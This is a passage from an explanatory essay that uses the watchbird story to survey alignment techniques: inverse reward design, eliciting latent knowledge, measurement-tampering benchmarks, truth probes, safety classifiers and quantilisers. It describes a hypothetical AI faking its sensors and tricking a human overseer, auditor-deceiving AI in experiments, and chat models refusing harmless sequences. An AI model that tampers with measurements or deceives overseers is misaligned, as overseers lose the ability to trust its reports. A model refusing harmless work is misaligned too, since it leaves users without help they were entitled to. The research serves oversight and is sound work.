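P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the probability of w before the machine receives the stated objective. The vector φ̃ records what the machine would do in the original setting if it pursued w̃, such as how many squares of grass it would cross. The product w·φ̃ is how good that behaviour is according to w. The number β reflects how skilled the designer is. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every objective the designer could have written, so that a possible objective does not become more probable merely because it gives all behaviour a high score.

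In an invented example, a watchbird's engineers could have written either "stop violence" or "stop nobody", and they chose "stop violence". They tested the bird on streets with one enraged killer and no surgeons. Three true aims are possible, all equally probable at the start, and β is 2.

| Possible true aim | Value of stopping the enraged killer | Value of stopping a surgeon | Probability after the update |
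|---|---|---|---|
| Stop all violence | +1 | +1 | 47% |
| Stop murder but leave surgeons alone | +1 | −10 | 47% |
| Leave everybody alone | −1 | −1 | 6% |

An engineer would write "stop violence" with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, under either of the first two aims, and with probability 0.12 under the third. Dividing each of these three probabilities by their sum gives the last column. The stated objective is therefore strong evidence against the third aim, but it does not distinguish between the first two, because the same behaviour serves both on streets without surgeons.

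The bird still has to use these probabilities to choose an action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample likely aims and choose the plan with the best worst-case result across the sample. Suppose the bird ignores any aim with a probability below 10 per cent. Stopping the enraged killer is worth +1 under both remaining aims, so the bird stops him. Stopping the surgeon could be worth −10, so it leaves him alone, even though nobody told it anything about surgery.

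Whether the bird stops the hired killer depends on which aims the engineers included. Both remaining aims in the table favour stopping him. But the test streets had no calm attackers either, so an aim that counted interfering with any calm person as harmful would be just as probable as those two. If the engineers had included that aim, the bird would let him shoot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their robot avoids whatever is new, so it would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava.

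In simulations, the test maps were 5 per cent lava, and robots using the method entered it less often than robots that took the objective literally. This held even when the robots had no lava sensor and received only a list of 50 numbers for each square. All the robots did worse when the objective relied on a classifier that could label terrain only as dirt, grass or target. Robots that took the objective literally did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. Robots using the new method had to reason about terrain that the classifier had already labelled, which made it harder to work out where the objective was uncertain. A murder detector whose objective relied on a faulty classifier of violence would probably have the same problem.

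Like KWIK learning, the method also needs something close to the true aim to be among the possibilities it considers. Asking further questions could reduce the excess caution. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) has the machine ask its designer to choose between possible objectives, using the questions whose answers would be most informative. This did substantially better than the original method in test settings. A watchbird's engineers might be asked to choose between an objective that stops surgeons and one that does not, which is much easier than defining murder.

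### Aiming at the world instead of the sensor

A machine with a well-chosen objective can still pursue the wrong thing if the objective refers to a sensor reading. Yudkowsky's slogan for avoiding this is "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger". If a city rewards a machine whenever the murder readings fall, the readings are the finger, and murder itself is what the city is trying to point at. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, describes a related difficulty, the *pointers problem*. People care about things in their own picture of the world, such as whether someone died unlawfully, and a machine's picture may contain nothing that corresponds to them.

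Taylor and colleagues describe a machine whose task is to put a sandwich in a room. A camera, a scale and a person with a button report whether it has succeeded. The machine could instead put a printed picture in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and trick the person into pressing the button. The training examples never distinguished a real sandwich from a false report of one, so they do not determine which the machine will aim for.

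Their proposal starts with one state, G, in which there is certainly a sandwich, because a person put it there. The machine then scores any other state S by how close it is to G:

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖².

φ compresses a description of the world into a few numbers that help predict what the machine would observe later. A room with a sandwich and a room with a picture of one look alike now, but not after someone moves the camera, so φ should separate them. The proposal fails if the machine connects itself to a simulation that also fakes all its future observations. Taylor and colleagues suggest requiring φ to change slowly, so that its value for the simulated room stays close to its value just before the machine entered the simulation, and far from G. They had not formalised or tested this.

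For murder, G might be an evening when everyone involved is known to have come home safely. This should help with the hired killer, because his victim's death changes the world regardless of his pulse. The surgeon is a harder case, because a patient's body halfway through an operation is in a very different state from that of someone safe at home. The difference between surgery and murder depends partly on purpose and law, so the machine's model of the world would have to include them as well.

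In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, published a report on *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means extracting information that a machine has but does not report. Its example is a machine guarding a diamond in a vault. The machine may have information that the diamond is gone even though the camera still shows it. Developers could train a "reporter" to answer questions about the vault, using cases in which people know the answer. But a reporter that translates the machine's information into answers would fit those cases no better than one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when the camera is wrong, and people cannot supply the correct answers in those cases. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise describes the main challenge as finding patterns that generalise to questions human evaluators cannot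 check.

### Experiments on tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the vault into an experiment by generating short computer programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" manipulate a list that initially contains a diamond. Three measurements check for the diamond's shine, hardness and name. The measurements always matched the truth in 5,000 trusted programs but sometimes did not in 20,000 untrusted ones, as when a robber took the diamond and left behind something that passed all three checks. All three measurements correctly indicated a diamond in 40 per cent of the untrusted programs and wrongly indicated one in 10 per cent, so when all three indicated a diamond, they were wrong one time in five.

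The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to tell from its activations whether the diamond was really there. They could use the true answers only for the trusted programs. One technique used untrusted programs whose measurements conflicted, since a conflict suggests that only some of them were tampered with. A probe trained to recognise signs of such conflict might also recognise tampering that affected all three measurements.

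On the diamond task, four techniques beat the simplest methods, though the paper is inconsistent about whether they came close to a probe trained on the true answers. On stories about an AI that might deceive its auditors, such a probe was almost perfect, and none of the techniques came close to it. On programs that might pass their tests and still be wrong, no technique closed much of the gap. The last task most resembles one that engineers already face, but the model predicted the tests' results poorly, which limited every technique.

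Greco is a false "all clear" of the same kind. His pulse, glands and brain wave all indicate that he is harmless. If the machine also has a video of him watching a doorway with a hand on his pistol, it may have predicted what he is going to do, and a good probe could detect that prediction. The method does not cover the surgeon. Roger and colleagues assume that the measurements almost always show that all is well when it is, but a surgeon's knife sets off a violence sensor even though nobody is being murdered.

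In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors to flag cases in which a model's internal activity differed substantially from its activity in training. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses, which would not include a watchbird.

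Probes trained to detect truth in a model's activations have similar limits. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect from the fourth layer of a model onwards. But between the fourth and tenth layers, their AUC on similar statements containing "not" was close to 0, meaning that they almost always ranked false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. The fault disappeared in the middle layers. A developer who tested only statements without "not" would have had no reason to prefer the middle layers to the earlier ones.

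*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found a case much like ARC's two reporters. When a model has always given the answer its instructions prescribe, and that answer has always been true, a probe may learn to detect either the truth or the prescribed answer. It can fail when the two differ, even though a simple probe with suitable training could have recovered the truth from the same activations. The result is hopeful in one respect, because the fault lies in the training examples, which developers can change.

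### Stating the category in words

Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* begin with a written list of the kinds of content the company permits and forbids. A language model generates examples of each kind, and the developers use them to train classifiers that check users' questions and the model's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports results on a random sample of prompts from people hired or invited to attack the system. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16 per cent of these prompts, and ordinary safety training reduced this only to about 14 per cent. A classifier on the questions reduced it to 2 per cent, and classifiers on both questions and answers reduced it to 0.5 per cent.

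An improved version wrongly flagged about 1.74 per cent of ordinary traffic, while the later production system flagged only 0.05 per cent of real traffic. The developers reduced false alarms without giving up protection. Of the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared, the production system had the lowest rate of serious failures per thousand attempts.

Anthropic's classifiers learn the policy in training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models instead receive a policy along with each piece of text, reason about how the policy applies, and return a label. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) says users can read the full reasoning, and a moderator can rewrite the policy without training a new model. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for subjects with many fine distinctions, where developers have few labelled examples and can tolerate a slower answer.

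Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model was right 46.3 per cent of the time on OpenAI's internal test with several policies, and GPT-5 43.2 per cent. Such scores can understate a model's accuracy on each policy if a case counts as right only when every policy's label is right. Five independent labels, each right 86 per cent of the time, would all be right in only 47 per cent of cases. But OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still did better on complex tasks, so written policies have not made such examples unnecessary.

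General-purpose chat models can be much more cautious than a dedicated classifier. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how three of them screened biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8 per cent of the toxins and 37.6 per cent of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4 per cent of the toxins and 6.6 per cent of the harmless sequences, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of either. A refusal does not show that the model identified a hazard, and counting refusals as detections instead of leaving them out changed the measured hit rate about tenfold.

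A written policy could cover both test cases by defining murder as the unlawful and intentional killing of a person, excluding operations meant to benefit the patient, and stating that the killer's mood is irrelevant. Given accurate descriptions of the surgeon and Greco, a modern language model would probably classify both correctly. But something has to produce those descriptions, and they may omit facts the policy depends on. The model could not identify Greco as a murderer if told only that a man is leaning against a building with one hand in his pocket, and it might classify the surgeon as one if told that a masked man is cutting open an unconscious woman.

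The wording is the other weak point. Macintyre's second condition was also a written policy, and a model that applied it faithfully would still flag butchers. Better drafting would fix that, but words such as "benefit" and "unlawful" are also open to interpretation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares developers' rules for AI systems with statutes, which courts also have to interpret. It focuses mainly on how different readings of the same rule lead to inconsistent results, and argues that most technical work is about making models obey rules, with less attention to what the rules mean.

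*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a different concern, that a model may settle on one of several reasonable meanings of a word such as "harmful" and present it as the only one. Suppose ten models judge whether separating conjoined twins is murder when one twin will die. If they split five to five, the rule is giving inconsistent results. If all ten answer "no", the results are consistent, but the models may share an interpretation that many people would reject, and their agreement makes that choice of interpretation harder to notice.

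Even so, a policy in words has an advantage over a rule hidden in a network's weights. Surgeons, lawyers and families can read the policy and object to a particular phrase before anyone uses it, which nobody could have done with a threshold on a brain wave.

### Limiting what a wrong detection can do

Designers can also accept that a detector will sometimes be wrong and reduce the consequences. One approach is *mild optimisation*, which means pursuing a goal well enough instead of as hard as possible. Setting a fixed target does not guarantee mild optimisation. If engineers tell a machine to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, the first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would also meet the target.

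Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantiliser* in 2015 as an alternative to a machine that maximises its score. It takes a set of possible actions, each with a probability that reflects what would be normal, and ranks them by how well they should achieve the goal. It then picks at random from the top of the ranking, for example the top 1 per cent. Suppose police planners would ordinarily come up with 10,000 plans for lowering the city's murder readings, all equally probable, and the most effective is to sedate everyone. A maximiser would always choose sedation, while a quantiliser would pick from the top 100 plans and choose sedation once in 100 times on average.

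More generally, picking from the top 1 per cent can make any action at most 100 times as probable as it was before. If the normal probability of a disastrous plan is one in a million, the quantiliser's is at most one in 10,000. This protection fails if disastrous plans are common among the normal ones. If 1 per cent of the 10,000 plans were disastrous and these scored highest, the quantiliser would always choose one of them. Taylor and colleagues regard this as the method's main difficulty, since designers need a collection of actions in which a random one is safe but one from the top 1 per cent will probably complete the task.

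A quantiliser does not improve detection, so a watchbird that wrongly flagged a surgeon would still flag him. But if it chose among the things police officers normally do, it would be much more likely to question him than to shock him. The same restraint might also give Greco time to fire.

A system can match its response to the strength of the evidence by giving each response its own threshold probability of murder, set by the relative harm of its errors. If a missed murder is 99 times as bad as a needless shock, the threshold for a shock is 1 in 100. A needless visit from an officer does much less harm, so if a missed murder is 9,999 times as bad as that, the threshold for a visit is 1 in 10,000. The imaginary city detector's alarms are right about once in 1,000 times, which would justify a visit but not a shock. A visit would still be justified if it prevented only half as many murders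 as a shock, which would raise its threshold to about 1 in 5,000.

Alternatively, a person could review each alarm before the machine acts. Most reviewers would dismiss an alarm about a surgeon as soon as they saw the operating theatre. But review takes time, and some people will die while it goes on, as Sheckley's police found with the device that only flashed a warning.

If reviewers check each alarm before the city acts, the number of murders it still prevents depends on how quickly murders follow alarms. The city's detector raises about 100 false alarms a day and flags 35 real murders a year in time to stop them. Suppose a review takes ten minutes, and 14 of the 35 murders happen before it ends. Reviewers confirm 90 per cent of the other 21 real alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones. The city then stops about 19 murders a year instead of 35, but it shocks about 365 innocent people instead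 of 36,500.

With review, therefore, 16 more people die and about 36,000 fewer people are shocked, or roughly 2,260 fewer shocks for each life lost. Someone who thinks a missed murder is 99 times as bad as a needless shock should want the review, while someone who thinks it is 10,000 times as bad should let the machine give the shock at once. A mixed design could narrow the disagreement, for example by sounding a siren immediately but giving a shock only after a person has reviewed the case.

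The 1 per cent may be optimistic, because only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. Reviewers could dismiss every alarm and be right 99.9 per cent of the time. If they rarely saw a clear case, they might instead start to confirm ambiguous ones, as Levari's students did with faces. The city could mix in recordings of known cases and tell reviewers whether they judged them correctly. It would also need to review some people who did not set off an alarm, because reviewers who saw only alarms would miss cases like Greco's.
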